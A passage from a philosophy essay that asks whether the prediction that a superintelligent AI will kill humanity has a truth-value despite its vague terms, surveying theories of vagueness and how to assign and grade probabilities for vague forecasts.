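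"Superintelligent" would work the same way. Out of 1,000 mental tasks, there would be an exact number, say 873, that a machine must master to be superintelligent, though nobody could ever discover that number. The claim would be false if the machine that killed everyone had mastered 872 tasks, but true if it had mastered one more.

This sounds absurd, but Williamson argues that denying it is worse. *Epistemic vagueness* sets out an argument that he published in 1992. Applied to a borderline machine, it runs like this:

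1. Suppose that "this machine is superintelligent" is neither true nor false.
2. The sentence is true exactly if the machine is superintelligent, and false exactly if the machine is not superintelligent.
3. So it is not the case that the machine either is superintelligent or isn't.
4. So the machine is not superintelligent, and it is also not the case that it is not superintelligent, which is a contradiction.

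Anyone who believes in truth-value gaps has to reject one of these steps, and all of them look like common sense.

Williamson also explains why we can't find the boundary. The way people use a word fixes what it applies to, and slightly different usage would have put the boundary somewhere else. Suppose someone believes that 873 tasks are just enough. Even if she is right, the boundary could easily have been at 874, and she would still have believed it was 873. She is right only by luck, so she doesn't know it. Knowledge requires a *margin for error*, so we can know that a machine is superintelligent only if it is some distance past the boundary.

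Crispin Wright (2021), in *Intuitionism and the Sorites Paradox*, points out that this shows only that we couldn't locate a sharp boundary if there were one, and gives us no reason to think there is one. He is right, but Williamson uses the argument from contradiction to show that there is. In an earlier paper, *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness* (1995), Wright calls the best defences of hidden boundaries "merely tours de force". Williamson (1996), in *Wright on the epistemic conception of vagueness*, replies that understanding what we say doesn't guarantee that we can see whether it is true.

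It is still hard to believe that our careless use of "superintelligent" could set the boundary at 873 mental tasks rather than 874. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, epistemicists answer that our usage doesn't have to fix every boundary, because some boundaries are more natural than others and the world can fix them. That may be plausible for "water", but nothing in nature seems to make one number of mental tasks a better boundary than the next.

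The philosopher Hartry Field makes a related objection, that a rational man can't fear that he has just crossed the threshold into being old. An engineer would sound equally comical if she worried that today's new skill was the one that had made her machine superintelligent. Epistemicists reply that if she bets against each of the thousand skills being the decisive one, and the machine goes from clearly not superintelligent to clearly superintelligent, she must lose one of her bets. But this assumes that every bet has a winner, which people who believe in truth-value gaps deny.

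### True on every reading

Kit Fine's *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975) treats vagueness as a deficiency of meaning, not a lack of knowledge. The way we use a vague word leaves some cases undecided, and we could decide them without changing what the word already means. On Fine's theory, called *supervaluationism*, a vague sentence is true if it is true on every permitted way of making it completely precise, false if it is false on every one of them, and otherwise neither.

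Fine's main argument concerns the links between vague statements. Suppose a blob of colour is on the border between pink and red and is also borderline small. "The blob is pink", "the blob is red" and "the blob is small" are all indefinite. "The blob is pink and small" is indefinite too, but "the blob is pink and red" is false, because we can't draw the boundary so that one shade is both. As with the sea battle, the truth-values of the parts don't settle the truth-value of the whole, and we have to look at how we could make all the words precise together.

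Similar links apply to AI. We can draw the boundary of "superintelligent" in many places, but if we count AlphaZero as superintelligent, we must also count a machine that does everything AlphaZero does and far more.

Supervaluationism solves the heap paradox by rejecting the principle that one more task never makes the difference. Some task makes the difference wherever we draw the boundary, but which task depends on the boundary. Critics think this is cheating, because the supervaluationist asserts that there is a decisive task but denies that any particular task is decisive. They make the same complaint about "either the uploaded people died or they didn't", which is true on every reading although neither half is true on every reading.

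Fine replies with an example of ambiguity. John has gone to the river to fish, and somebody says that he went to the bank. We can't call the statement true or false without knowing which kind of bank the speaker meant. But "John went to the bank or he didn't" is true whichever kind the speaker meant, as long as it was the same kind both times.

Another complaint is that a sentence isn't true now just because it would be true if we made it precise. Fine sees no point in withholding truth from a sentence that would be true however we made it precise. This seems right in practice. We can truly say that a two-metre-tall man is tall without first deciding where tallness starts.

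Fine avoids Williamson's contradiction by distinguishing two notions of truth. On the first, "this machine is superintelligent" is true exactly if the machine is superintelligent, as the second step requires, and this notion is as vague as the word "superintelligent". Fine thinks that when we ordinarily call a sentence true, we mean that it is *definitely* true in that first sense. A borderline machine is neither definitely superintelligent nor definitely not superintelligent, so the sentence can be neither true nor false in the ordinary sense without contradiction. Williamson thinks ordinary truth is the first notion, and much of their dispute is about which of the two is the ordinary one.

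Under supervaluationism, showing that a sentence isn't true doesn't show that it is false. A critic who proved that the claim about AI isn't true might have proved only that the future is a borderline case of what the claim predicts.

### Eight readings and five futures

To apply supervaluationism to the claim, suppose that it has three unclear parts with two readings each:

- "superintelligent" means either that a system beats all humans in one domain, or that it outmatches humanity in nearly all domains;
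- "we die" means either that no biological human is left, or that no successor is left either;
- "will" means either within 100 years of when somebody builds the system, or ever.

These choices make eight readings (2 × 2 × 2). The missing date is an omission rather than vagueness. But Fine applies the same rule to ambiguous sentences as to vague ones, and we can extend it to a missing date as long as the speaker hasn't said which reading she intends.

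The table scores the claim in five imaginary futures. In any future where a system kills everyone, it leaves no successors. In the uploading future, the uploads count as successors and survive forever.

| "Superintelligent" | "We die" | "Will" | General system kills everyone in five years | Humanity and its successors flourish for ever | Narrow military system kills everyone within the century | General system forces everyone to upload within the century | General system kills everyone after 300 years |
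|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One domain | No human left | 100 years | True | False | True | True | False |
| One domain | No human left | Ever | True | False | True | True | True |
| One domain | No successor either | 100 years | True | False | True | False | False |
| One domain | No successor either | Ever | True | False | True | False | True |
| Nearly all | No human left | 100 years | True | False | False | True | False |
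| Nearly all | No human left | Ever | True | False | False | True | True |
| Nearly all | No successor either | 100 years | True | False | False | False | False |
| Nearly all | No successor either | Ever | True | False | False | False | True |
| **True on** | | | **8 of 8** | **0 of 8** | **4 of 8** | **4 of 8** | **4 of 8** |
| **Verdict** | | | **True** | **False** | **Neither** | **Neither** | **Neither** |

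The claim is true in the first future and false in the second, although nobody has settled what "superintelligent", "we die" or "will" means. In the other three futures it is neither true nor false, because in each one a different term applies on some readings but not on others: "superintelligent" in the case of the military system, "we die" in the case of the uploading, and "will" in the case of the 300-year delay.

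Two of the eight rows, the strictest and loosest readings, are enough to reach the verdicts. A system that outmatches humanity in nearly all domains also beats all humans in one. If neither humans nor successors are left, no humans are left, and whatever happens within 100 years happens at some time. So the claim is true on all eight readings if it is true on the strictest (nearly all domains, no successors, 100 years), and false on all eight if it is false on the loosest (one domain, no humans, ever). The outcome that Yudkowsky and Soares fear is close to the first future, which satisfies even the strictest reading. If they are right about what will happen, the choice of reading doesn't affect whether the claim is true.

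On Fine's theory, the claim is neither true nor false if even one of its readings differs from the others in truth value, so "4 of 8" doesn't mean that the claim is half true. The number also depends on which readings we chose, and adding a third time limit would change it.

A speaker can close some of the gaps in advance. If she says she means only general systems, the first four rows no longer apply and the military future makes her claim false. If she says she means biological humans, the uploading future makes it true. She can clarify one term at a time, and each clarification helps only in the futures where that term matters.

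On *subvaluationism*, the mirror image of Fine's theory, a sentence is true if it is true on at least one reading and false if it is false on at least one. The claim is then both true and false in the last three futures, while the verdicts on the first two stay the same. Subvaluationists need a logic in which a contradiction doesn't imply everything. Fine suspects that the choice between "neither true nor false" and "both" may be purely verbal, but he prefers "neither" because it fits better with how we use "true" when we assert and check things.

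*Supervaluationism without Gaps* (2013) sets out a version of Fine's method that has no truth-value gaps. Fine later proposed a different approach, on which vagueness belongs to a range of cases and never to a single case. On this approach, a series of increasingly capable machines can be indeterminate as a series, but we can't pick out one machine and deny that it either is or isn't superintelligent. This would undermine a sceptic's claim that a particular sentence is neither true nor false.

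However, the new approach has the serious drawback of blocking some very simple reasoning, as Williamson shows in his review of Fine's 2020 book. Suppose you know that Janet will be at a party, and a reliable friend tells you that Janet and John won't both be there. In Fine's new logic you can't deduce that John won't be there.

### Degrees of truth

Other theories allow a statement to be partly true. After introducing his third truth-value, Łukasiewicz developed systems with infinitely many, from 0 for completely false to 1 for completely true. A machine that has mastered half of the mental tasks might then be superintelligent to degree 0.5.

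In the usual version of the theory that truth comes in degrees, the negation of a statement has a degree of truth of 1 minus that of the original statement, and an "and" statement is as true as its less true part. Suppose a machine is superintelligent to degree 0.7, and what it does to us counts as killing to degree 0.4. Then "this machine is superintelligent and killed us" is true to degree 0.4. If the same statement about any other machine is no truer, the claim that a superintelligent AI will kill us is also true to degree 0.4.

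In his 2008 book *Vagueness and Degrees of Truth*, Nicholas Smith defended the view that truth comes in degrees. He thinks that if two things are very similar in the respects that matter for a vague word, then statements applying the word to them must be very similar in truth. A machine with 872 skills is almost the same as one with 873, so it would be strange if it were completely false that the first is superintelligent and completely true that the second is. If truth comes in degrees, the claim that a machine is superintelligent can become gradually truer as the number of skills increases.

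Degrees of truth also give an attractive solution to the heap paradox. Suppose the degree to which a machine counts as superintelligent falls evenly from 1 to 0 as it loses a thousand skills one by one. By Łukasiewicz's rule, each step of the argument ("if a machine with this many skills is superintelligent, so is a machine with one fewer") is then true to degree 0.999. Each step seems acceptable because it is very nearly true, but the small losses add up over a thousand steps, making the conclusion completely false.

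Degrees of truth cause trouble when we combine statements. Williamson (2016) imagines two heaps that are identical, grain by grain, and are each a heap to degree 0.5. By the usual rules, it is also half true that only the right-hand one is a heap. But that should be completely false, because the two don't differ. We can make the same objection with two identical copies of a model that is superintelligent to degree 0.5. "The first copy is superintelligent and the second isn't" comes out half true, although the copies have the same abilities.

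Defenders can point out that in experiments people sometimes accept contradictory descriptions of borderline cases, such as that a man both is and isn't tall. This evidence helps with a single man, but it is hard to believe that anyone would accept that two exact duplicates differ. A better reply is to change the rules for combining degrees of truth. The philosopher Dorothy Edgington, for example, combines them like probabilities, so a contradiction can have degree 0 even when its halves don't. That answers Williamson's example, but we then can't calculate the degree of an "and" statement from the degrees of its parts alone.

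The exact numbers are also suspicious. Nobody could say why an upload counts as dead to degree 0.4 rather than 0.41, and a theory that replaces one hidden boundary with infinitely many looks like a step backwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests comparing the theory to drawing a circle out of straight lines. One line or a triangle is a poor approximation, but a polygon with thousands of sides is very close. If the degrees are only a model, we shouldn't take 0.4 literally. In the model, the prediction is still completely true if a general system clearly massacres us, and completely false if we survive lastingly.

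### Standards that move with the conversation

*Contextualists* think that the boundary of a vague word depends on the conversation. The word "tomorrow" refers to a different day depending on when we use it, although its meaning stays the same. Similarly, the standards for "tall" or "superintelligent" can change from one conversation to the next, or even within one.

Diana Raffman, one of the theory's defenders, tested a prediction about how people classify a series of colours running from blue to green. Once people have switched from "blue" to "green" and go back along the series, they continue to say "green" for some shades that they called blue the first time. The boundary moves as they look for it. Similarly, someone who decides that the latest AI model is superintelligent might start to call the previous model superintelligent too, though she refused to when it came out.

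Delia Graff Fara argues that what a vague word applies to depends on the speaker's interests. A gardener might call dandelions weeds, while a farmer who grows them for wine would not. Similarly, a general might call a machine superintelligent if it is far better than us at strategy and engineering, while a literary critic would also want it to write great novels. If a machine that met only the general's standard killed everybody, the claim could be true when the general makes it and false when the critic does.

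On this theory, if someone makes the claim in 2026, the standards of her conversation at that time determine what she predicted. By 2050, people may have raised their standards as machines improved, and they may refuse to call a machine superintelligent even if it would have amazed everyone earlier. They could be right by their own standards, but that wouldn't show that her prediction was false. On Stewart Shapiro's version, speakers also have some discretion in borderline cases, so one person can correctly count the prediction as fulfilled and another can correctly refuse.

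Jason Stanley objects that we can hold the context fixed and still get the paradox, as in "If this model is superintelligent, then the next weaker one is too, and if that one is, then the one after it is too." The word "too" forces us to use "superintelligent" in the same way throughout, but the argument is as tempting as before. Contextualists can reply that vague words are only similar to words such as "tomorrow" and don't follow exactly the same rules, but they would then have to explain which rules vague words do follow.

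Contextualism also leaves borderline cases within a single conversation, and contextualists disagree about whether statements about them have truth-values. So the theory is best seen as an addition to the others. We can use it to work out whose standards apply to the claim, but we need another theory to work out what truth-value, if any, the claim has when those standards don't settle it.

### The answer to the sceptical argument

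In his review of Fine, Williamson predicts that every theory of vagueness will have drawbacks, and that people will continue to choose the one whose drawbacks bother them least. Fortunately, we can answer the sceptic without choosing between these four theories.

The four theories agree about the clear futures. If a general system kills everyone within five years and leaves no successors, the claim is true for an epistemicist, true on all of Fine's readings, true to degree 1, and true by the standards of any ordinary conversation. If humanity flourishes forever, the claim is false on all four theories. They disagree only about borderline futures, such as the one with uploading. Vague words can therefore leave the claim without a truth-value only if the actual future is borderline, and on Williamson's theory the claim has a truth-value even then.

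The second premise of the sceptical argument was that a sentence whose main terms have no agreed meaning has no content that could be true. If "no agreed meaning" covers the disagreement between the eight readings, the first two futures are counterexamples, because people who disagree about all three terms would still have to give the same verdict about each future.

To show that the actual future will probably be borderline, the sceptic would need to argue about what machines will do, for example that AI is more likely to absorb us than to kill us. He could point out that history is messy and that three of the five futures in the table are borderline, but those five were chosen to illustrate the rule, so their proportions aren't evidence of what will happen. An argument about machines would be a forecast of his own, so he could no longer dismiss the subject on the grounds that its terms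 are vague.

We don't know whether the claim that a superintelligent AI will kill us has a truth-value, because we don't know which future is coming. But this ignorance doesn't make the claim meaningless, just as not knowing who will win doesn't make "the winner will be tall" meaningless.

Whether the claim has a truth-value in a borderline future may also matter less than it seems. The philosopher Andrew Bacon holds that it is irrational to care about a vague matter for its own sake. On his view, once you know exactly how old a fossil is, you have no reason to keep caring whether it is "very old". Jack Spencer (2022), in *Intrinsically Desiring the Vague*, thinks this goes too far, because we can rationally care about some vague things, such as truth. But he finds Bacon's view plausible for pain, if pain is vague. We should then care how much something hurts rather than whether it just passes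 the threshold for "pain".

If uploading is a borderline case of dying in this sense, someone deciding whether to resist it should ask what the uploads would experience and whether they would have any freedom. Once she knew that, she might not need to decide whether to call it death, unless survival is a further fact, as some theories of personal identity imply.

### When it is unclear which readings count

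"Permitted reading" is also a vague term, though the table assumed that we know which readings to include. Fine imagines that Herbert is a borderline case of a bald man and that James has slightly less hair. It may be unclear whether James is bald or only borderline bald, which would make him a borderline case of a borderline case. Philosophers call this *higher-order vagueness*.

The claim about AI has the same problem. Suppose a general system takes over within the century and rules forever over living people who can't make any meaningful choices. Biological humans remain, so the claim is false on all eight readings. But Cappelen and colleagues count humanity as destroyed in such a world, and someone might allow a third reading of "we die", on which humanity is either dead or permanently powerless. The claim would then be true on four of twelve readings, which would make it neither true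 nor false. If ordinary usage doesn't settle whether the third reading is allowed, it is unclear whether the claim is false or neither true nor false.

Higher-order vagueness is a difficulty for supervaluationism. Fine put a gap between true and false to avoid a sharp line between them, but now there seems to be a sharp line between the true cases and the gap. Adding another gap there raises the same problem one level up. Fine admits that our intuitions run out after the second or third level. Alexander Pruss (2023), in a post published with *Our sharp existence*, suspects that the vagueness stops after some finite number of levels, while Wright doubts that higher-order vagueness exists at all. Williamson counts it in favour of epistemicism because his account of our ignorance predicts it. He argues that if we need a margin for error to know where a boundary is, we also need one to know how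 far our knowledge reaches.

The difficulty doesn't affect every future, just as noon is clearly day even though it is unclear exactly when dusk turns into night, and perhaps also when dusk begins. With the third reading included, the claim is true on all twelve readings if a general system kills everyone in five years, and still false on all twelve if humanity flourishes forever with its freedom intact.

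A sceptic could use a new version of the heap argument to argue that the claim can never be true on every permitted reading, but this version fails if the original does. It assumes that if a reading is permitted, a very slightly looser or stricter one is permitted too. After enough steps, we could permit a reading on which a pocket calculator is superintelligent, another on which no possible machine is, and a third on which being mildly inconvenienced counts as dying. The original applies the same reasoning to "heap" instead of "permitted" and concludes that a single grain of wheat is a heap.

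### If nothing is superintelligent

The reasoning works under one theory. In 1979 the philosopher Peter Unger held that vague terms can't apply to anything. He accepted that there are no heaps or children, though he agreed that it is useful to talk as if there were.

If this *nihilism* is right, nothing will ever be superintelligent, so "a superintelligent AI will kill us" is false in all five futures, including the one where a machine wipes us out in five years. If vague words are instead nonsense, as in a variant Pruss mentions, the claim has no truth-value in any future, as the sceptical argument requires.

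But either version of the sceptic's argument would also apply to ordinary predictions, because "fire", "rain" and "patient" are vague too. If vagueness makes a claim meaningless, then "the patient will die without the operation" is as meaningless as any prediction about AI. If it makes a claim false, then "a fire will destroy your house" is false whatever happens, and "no fire will destroy your house" is true even if the house burns down.

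Unger can answer that some of these sentences are useful even though they aren't strictly true. A fire warning, for example, is useful because it makes people leave the building. But then he needs a way to tell useful warnings from useless ones, and he would have to judge a warning about superintelligent AI the same way, by asking what the machines are likely to do. A nihilist who does that is having the same argument about AI as other people, but calls the warning "useful" instead of "true".

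Nihilism also undermines the sceptic's own complaint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point about the logician Gottlob Frege, who regarded vague terms as incoherent. The word "vague" seems to be vague itself, because there are borderline cases of vagueness. If vague words apply to nothing, then "vague" applies to nothing, so "superintelligent" isn't vague.

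## How to assign a probability to a vague prediction

People who worry about superintelligent AI often give a probability, such as 10%, to the claim that it will kill us. This number is normally a credence, a person's degree of belief that a statement is true. If a friend tosses a coin and covers it, your credence that it landed heads should be 50%, because you lack information that you would get if he uncovered the coin. With a borderline statement, no such information is missing. You can know everything about a man's hair and still hesitate to call him bald, so it is unclear what a 50% credence that he is bald would measure.

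Vague terms also make forecasts hard to grade. One common method penalizes a forecaster by the square of the difference between her probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the prediction comes true and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gave the claim 10% gets a penalty of 0.81 if a superintelligent AI kills us and 0.01 if none ever does. If a superintelligent AI instead uploads everyone's mind to a computer, we don't know which penalty to give her, because it's unclear whether that counts as killing us.

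### Ngo's objection to Bayesianism

The AI researcher Richard Ngo blames the difficulty of assigning a probability to a vague prediction on Bayesianism, the usual theory of belief. Bayesians hold that an ideal reasoner gives every statement a credence, keeps her credences consistent with the laws of probability, and revises them by a fixed rule when she gets new evidence. In *Why I'm not a Bayesian* (2024), Ngo rejects Bayesianism's assumption that every statement is either true or false.

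Ngo gives several kinds of counterexample. "The shop is 500 metres away" can be roughly true without being exactly true. "There is water in the refrigerator" is true if the refrigerator contains an aubergine, because aubergine cells contain water, but it would mislead a thirsty person. Other sentences are nonsense, such as the linguist Noam Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". Ngo distinguishes nonsense from falsehood by negating the sentence. "There is a tiger in my house" is false, and its negation is true, but the negation of Chomsky's sentence is still nonsense. The claim about AI is not nonsense by this test, because "no superintelligent AI will ever kill us" would be plainly true if humanity flourished forever.

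Ngo suggests degrees of truth for the cases in between, though he admits he can't say what makes a statement true to one degree rather than another. He cares more about his second proposal, which is to judge whole models rather than single statements. A model is a simplified description of some part of the world, such as a globe or a set of equations for the weather. "The Earth is a sphere" is mostly true, and it is exactly true that all points on a sphere's surface are equally far from its centre. Together they imply that all points on the Earth's surface are equally far from its centre, which is absurd because it would mean there are no mountains. Ngo's solution is that the geometry is exactly true inside the model, and the model as a whole is closer to the truth than a model of a flat Earth.

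He also thinks Bayesianism leaves out most of the work of science. Bayesians measure evidence in bits, and one bit rules out half the possibilities, so thirty bits would be enough to pick one theory out of a billion. If every physicist with a doctorate in the field had contributed a single bit about how to unite quantum physics with general relativity, we would have had the answer long ago. We still don't have it because the hard part is inventing the theories.

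Ngo concludes that people should not be very confident about complex subjects, such as superintelligence, for which nobody has a sophisticated model. He also wants people to distinguish credences based on rigorous models from those based on speculation, because the two look identical as percentages.

### What the friend meant by "extinct"

In the discussion of the essay, Ngo describes a friend who predicts that humanity will be extinct in 100 years but hasn't thought about uploading. Ngo also asks him about genetic engineering that turns our descendants into another species, and about freezing everybody for later revival. The friend hasn't considered these either, so Ngo thinks the prediction neither includes nor excludes them.

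Asking what the friend would have said if someone had raised these possibilities earlier doesn't help. He would have said that he obviously did or didn't mean to include some of them, but for others he would have had no idea, or his answer would have depended on how the question was put. Even a complete record of his brain at the moment he spoke might not contain an answer.

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, replied that a Bayesian can handle this without giving up two-valued truth. The Bayesian treats the meaning of the friend's sentence as a hidden variable, which she can't observe directly but can gather evidence about. Her evidence includes the words, the rest of the conversation, and whatever the friend says about his intentions. Wentworth adds that the Bayesian can stay uncertain about the meaning even after learning every physical fact about the friend, or about the whole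 world.

Wentworth's example is a simple model of a gas, in which the temperature determines how widely the particles' velocities vary. If you know the velocity of every particle, you can estimate the temperature very precisely, but you can't be certain of it, because a slightly different temperature could have produced the same velocities. The model contains only the particles, so there is nothing else to learn. When someone in the discussion asked what would resolve the remaining uncertainty, Wentworth answered that nothing would.

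The gas example shows that a consistent theory can contain uncertainty that no fact removes. But that uncertainty shrinks as more velocities are measured. With 200 velocities, the temperature is still uncertain by about 10%, while with as many velocities as there are particles in a litre of air, the uncertainty is far too small to matter. More facts about the friend may not narrow down his meaning in this way, because he never made up his mind about uploading.

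Wentworth accepts that the variables in someone's theory need not represent anything in the world. If he programmed a Bayesian machine to model its surroundings as a simple simulated world and then fed it pictures from a webcam, its variables would not correspond to anything in front of the camera. He thinks meaning is much better connected to reality than those variables are. A variable for the friend's meaning could be useful, for instance for predicting how he will react to a question about uploading. His reaction would show whether that prediction was right, but it is still unclear what would make a credence about his original meaning right or wrong.

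Ngo later objected that vagueness differs from uncertainty because only uncertainty follows the laws of probability. Suppose Wentworth expresses the vagueness of "sphere" by giving "the Earth is a sphere" a credence of at least 80%. He is also certain that all points on the surface of a sphere are equally far from its centre. The laws of probability then imply that he should be at least 80% confident that all points on the Earth's surface are equally far from its centre, even though he knows they are not.

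This objection works only if "sphere" changes its meaning partway through. If a sphere is anything roughly ball-shaped, the Earth is one, but then the points on a sphere's surface need not be equally far from its centre. If a sphere has to be perfect, those points must be equally far from the centre, but then the Earth isn't a sphere. So Wentworth can be 80% confident that the Earth is a sphere in whatever sense the speaker intended without believing that it has no mountains. He only has to avoid being certain that all points on a sphere's surface are equally far from its centre when he doesn't know which meaning is in use.

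Ngo also said that he should have started his essay with models. Starting with degrees of truth made readers think he mainly wanted to defend them, but he considers most formal theories of them fairly useless. He now suspects that uncertainty arises within a fixed way of using words, and that vagueness arises when people might change how they use words. He hopes to turn this into a formal theory.

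### Fuzzy logic and follow-up questions

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, defended degrees of truth (also called fuzzy logic) as a step in the right direction. His main argument comes from the liar paradox. "This sentence is false" would be false if it were true and true if it were false, so it can't be either. If the degrees of truth of a sentence and its negation add up to 1, the liar sentence can consistently have a degree of 0.5. Demski wants a theory that lets us think about whether our own beliefs are true, and he argues that such a theory must handle sentences like this one.

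Fuzzy logic's solution to the liar paradox faces a new paradox, "This sentence is completely false", which it avoids only by banning the phrase "completely false" in that exact sense. We can impose such a ban on a formal language, but hardly on English. In any case, the claim about superintelligent AI doesn't refer to itself, so the liar paradox is no reason to give it a degree of truth.

Demski's other argument applies to the claim more directly. We may not know how little hair makes a man bald, but if Sid has less hair than Jeff, anyone who calls Jeff bald must also call Sid bald. Degrees of truth record this order, and people then set a threshold on the scale in each conversation. Likewise, the claim would be truer if an AI killed 99% of humanity than if it killed 60%. But some futures don't fit on a single scale. If a narrow military system kills everyone, it is unclear whether the system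 counts as "superintelligent", and if a general system uploads everyone, it is unclear whether that counts as "kill". Someone could reasonably accept either future as fulfilling the claim and reject the other, so no single threshold reflects everyone's usage.

Other people in the discussion suggested asking a speaker what he meant when his words are unclear in a way that matters. A reader of *Evaluating the truth of statements in a world of ambiguous language*, a forum post responding to Ngo's essay, adds that the speaker may discover in the process that his idea was incoherent. The reader thinks we should worry about whether the idea in the speaker's mind is true, since the words only approximate it.

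This is good advice, but Ngo's friend has no settled idea that the words approximate. If he answers that uploading doesn't count, he is making a new, clearer prediction rather than reporting what he meant by the old one. That is usually just as useful. The reader also suggests asking why we want to know. If something in the kitchen is only borderline an aubergine, a hungry person can ask whether it is food, and a cook can ask whether it will work in the recipe. Similarly, someone worried about AI can ask whether her children will live to old age, and she doesn't need to decide whether uploading is extinction.

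### A distribution over meanings

We often can't ask what a speaker meant, because the speaker may have died or the prediction may come from a survey with thousands of respondents. *Evaluating the truth of statements in a world of ambiguous language* proposes giving each possible meaning a weight. Its example is a sentence that means "the man is sinking" if it is English and "the man is thoughtful" if it is bad German. The man is underwater and moving downwards, but he is also sitting cross-legged with a calm expression. To find the probability that the sentence is true, we multiply each meaning's weight by the probability that the sentence is true on that meaning, and add the results. If the sentence is 80% likely to be English, and the man is 95% likely to be sinking and 30% likely to be thoughtful, the probability that the sentence is true is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 30% = 82%.

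The claim works the same way. Suppose a listener considers three readings, all about this century, and gives them these invented weights and probabilities:

- a superintelligent AI will kill every human being (weight 0.5, probability 4%);
- a superintelligent AI will kill most human beings (weight 0.3, probability 10%);
- a superintelligent AI will kill most human beings or permanently disempower humanity (weight 0.2, probability 30%).

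Her credence in the claim is then 0.5 × 4% + 0.3 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 11%.

The calculation assumes that learning what the speaker meant would not change the listener's beliefs about AI. If only well-informed people used the strictest reading, for example, his use of it would be evidence about the danger, and she would have to use the probabilities she would hold after learning that he meant it that way.

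The weights can change with evidence too. The post points out that if someone says a shop is 500 metres away while holding a laser rangefinder, we should take the number more literally. If our listener learns that the speaker is a zoologist who always uses "kill us" to mean the death of the whole species, she might change the weights to 0.9, 0.1 and 0, which would lower her credence in the claim from 11% to 4.6%, although she has learned nothing about AI.

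One reader objected that the proposal turns vagueness into ambiguity on a massive scale. "Aubergine" would have perhaps a million exact meanings, whereas we normally think it has one meaning with blurred edges. Another asked what uncertainty the weights represent if the speaker had no exact meaning in mind. These are fair objections to the proposal as a theory of meaning, but the calculation doesn't depend on that theory, because degrees of truth give the same 11%.

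We can group the ways the century could go into four outcomes. In each outcome, we count the claim as true to a degree equal to the total weight of the readings that make it true.

| Outcome | Her credence | Degree to which the claim is true | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone | 4% | 1 | 4% |
| AI kills most people, but not all | 6% | 0.5 | 3% |
| AI disempowers humanity, but doesn't kill most people | 20% | 0.2 | 4% |
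| None of these | 70% | 0 | 0% |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **11%** |

On this version, 11% is the degree of truth she expects the claim to have, on average. Someone who believes that vague terms have sharp but hidden boundaries could instead use the weights to express uncertainty about where the boundary of "kill us" lies, and 11% would then be an ordinary credence that the claim is true. People who disagree about what vagueness is can therefore report the same number.

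### What 4%, 11% and 30% are good for

The listener could also report a range, from 4% to 30%. The claim is true on every reading only if an AI kills everyone, which she thinks is 4% likely. It is true on at least one reading if any of the first three outcomes happens, which she thinks is 30% likely. The difference, 26%, is the probability that the claim is true on some readings and false on others, in which case a supervaluationist would call it neither true nor false.

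The range runs from the lowest to the highest of her three probabilities because the readings are nested, meaning that whenever a stricter one is true, the looser ones are true as well. If the readings aren't nested, the range can be wider. For example, "within 40 years from now" and "within ten years of the first superintelligence" are not nested, since either can be true without the other. If a forecaster gives the first 6%, the second 7%, and both together 3%, then the claim has a 10% chance of being true on at least one reading (6 + 7 − 3), and the range is 3% to 10%. The weighted figure still lies between 6% and 7%, whatever the weights are.

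Which number to use depends on the purpose. The 4% is the probability that AI kills literally everyone, and a speaker can use it if she wants to be sure that no reasonable listener can later accuse her of exaggerating. The 30% is the probability of any outcome that a reasonable person could call the fulfilment of the prediction. It is useful to a government, which would want to prevent all of these outcomes, including those that some people wouldn't call killing.

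The 11% is useful for a bet that a referee will settle in 2100. If the weights match the chances that he will use each reading, 11% is the chance that he will decide the claim came true. It is also a reasonable best guess when we can't ask the speaker what he meant. But it is a poor summary of what the listener expects to happen, because it depends on her views about English as well as about AI. Someone who gave the three readings the same probabilities but weighted them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 would report 18.8%.

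Most of the 11% comes from futures with survivors. Only on the strictest reading does "AI kills us" imply that no one will be left to rebuild, and the probability on that reading is 4%. Someone who assumes the implication holds on every reading might also conclude that there is an 11% chance that no one will be left, which is the mistake in Ngo's example of the sphere.

### Credence when the precise facts are known

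Suppose the century has ended, an AI has killed 99% of humanity, and everyone knows this. Andrew Bacon thinks a survivor may still reasonably be uncertain whether the AI killed us. As Spencer explains, Bacon accepts that every statement is either true or false and that credences obey the laws of probability, but he denies that knowing all the precise facts must remove all doubt. If Harry has exactly 30,000 hairs and is borderline bald, you can know the number and still reasonably have a middling credence that he is bald.

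Bacon argues that what we learn from a vague statement can itself be vague. Suppose you consider it equally likely that Harry has one hair and that he has 30,000. A reliable friend tells you that he is bald. You should now think one hair more likely than 30,000, but you shouldn't rule out 30,000. Under the standard Bayesian rule, learning a precise fact can't have this effect, because it only rules out some possibilities and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. So your friend must have told you something vague.

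The same thing would happen if a perfectly reliable oracle told our listener only that the claim will come true. She had thought disempowerment was five times as likely as everyone dying (20% against 4%). If she followed Bacon's approach and used the degrees in the table as her credences in the claim given each outcome, she would now give each of these two outcomes 36%, and the remaining 27% to the outcome in which most people die. We can therefore learn a good deal about the future from a vague statement.

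Spencer contrasts this with a view inspired by the philosopher Hartry Field, on which the ideal credence in a borderline statement is zero. The denial of a borderline statement is also borderline, so its ideal credence is zero too. Our listener would then give the claim 4% and its denial 70%, and the other 26% would go to neither. This breaks the ordinary laws of probability, under which the probabilities of a statement and its denial add up to 100%, but mathematicians have well-developed theories of such credences. The view fits the range from 4% to 30%, because 4% is the credence in the claim and 30% is 100% minus the credence in its denial.

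Field's view has trouble with comparisons, however. Suppose Harry and Harrier are both borderline bald, and Harrier has more hair. It seems reasonable to be more confident that Harry is bald, but on Field's view both credences should be zero once we know that both men are borderline cases. Similarly, if killing 99% of humanity and killing 60% are both borderline cases of "killing us", we would have to be as unwilling to say that an AI "killed us" in the first case as in the second.

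The choice between the two views matters less if a person is deciding what to do. On Bacon's view, vague matters aren't worth caring about for their own sake, so the person can consider how likely and how bad each of the four outcomes is without having a credence in the claim. Spencer thinks Bacon goes too far, and gives the example of a father who looked away from his two-year-old in a park for 31 seconds. The father may know exactly what happened and still hope that looking away for that long was permissible. Similarly, someone who helped build a machine that uploaded everybody might know exactly what it did and still wonder whether she had done something wrong.

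### Whether vagueness is a reason for optimism

Vagueness lowers a person's credence in the claim only if she expects a borderline future, so the claim's vagueness alone doesn't show that nobody should think it likely. A pessimist who gives the three readings 90%, 92% and 95% gets a weighted figure of 91.6% with the original weights, and her figure for the strictest reading is still 90%. She may be badly wrong about AI, but defining her terms would not correct that error.

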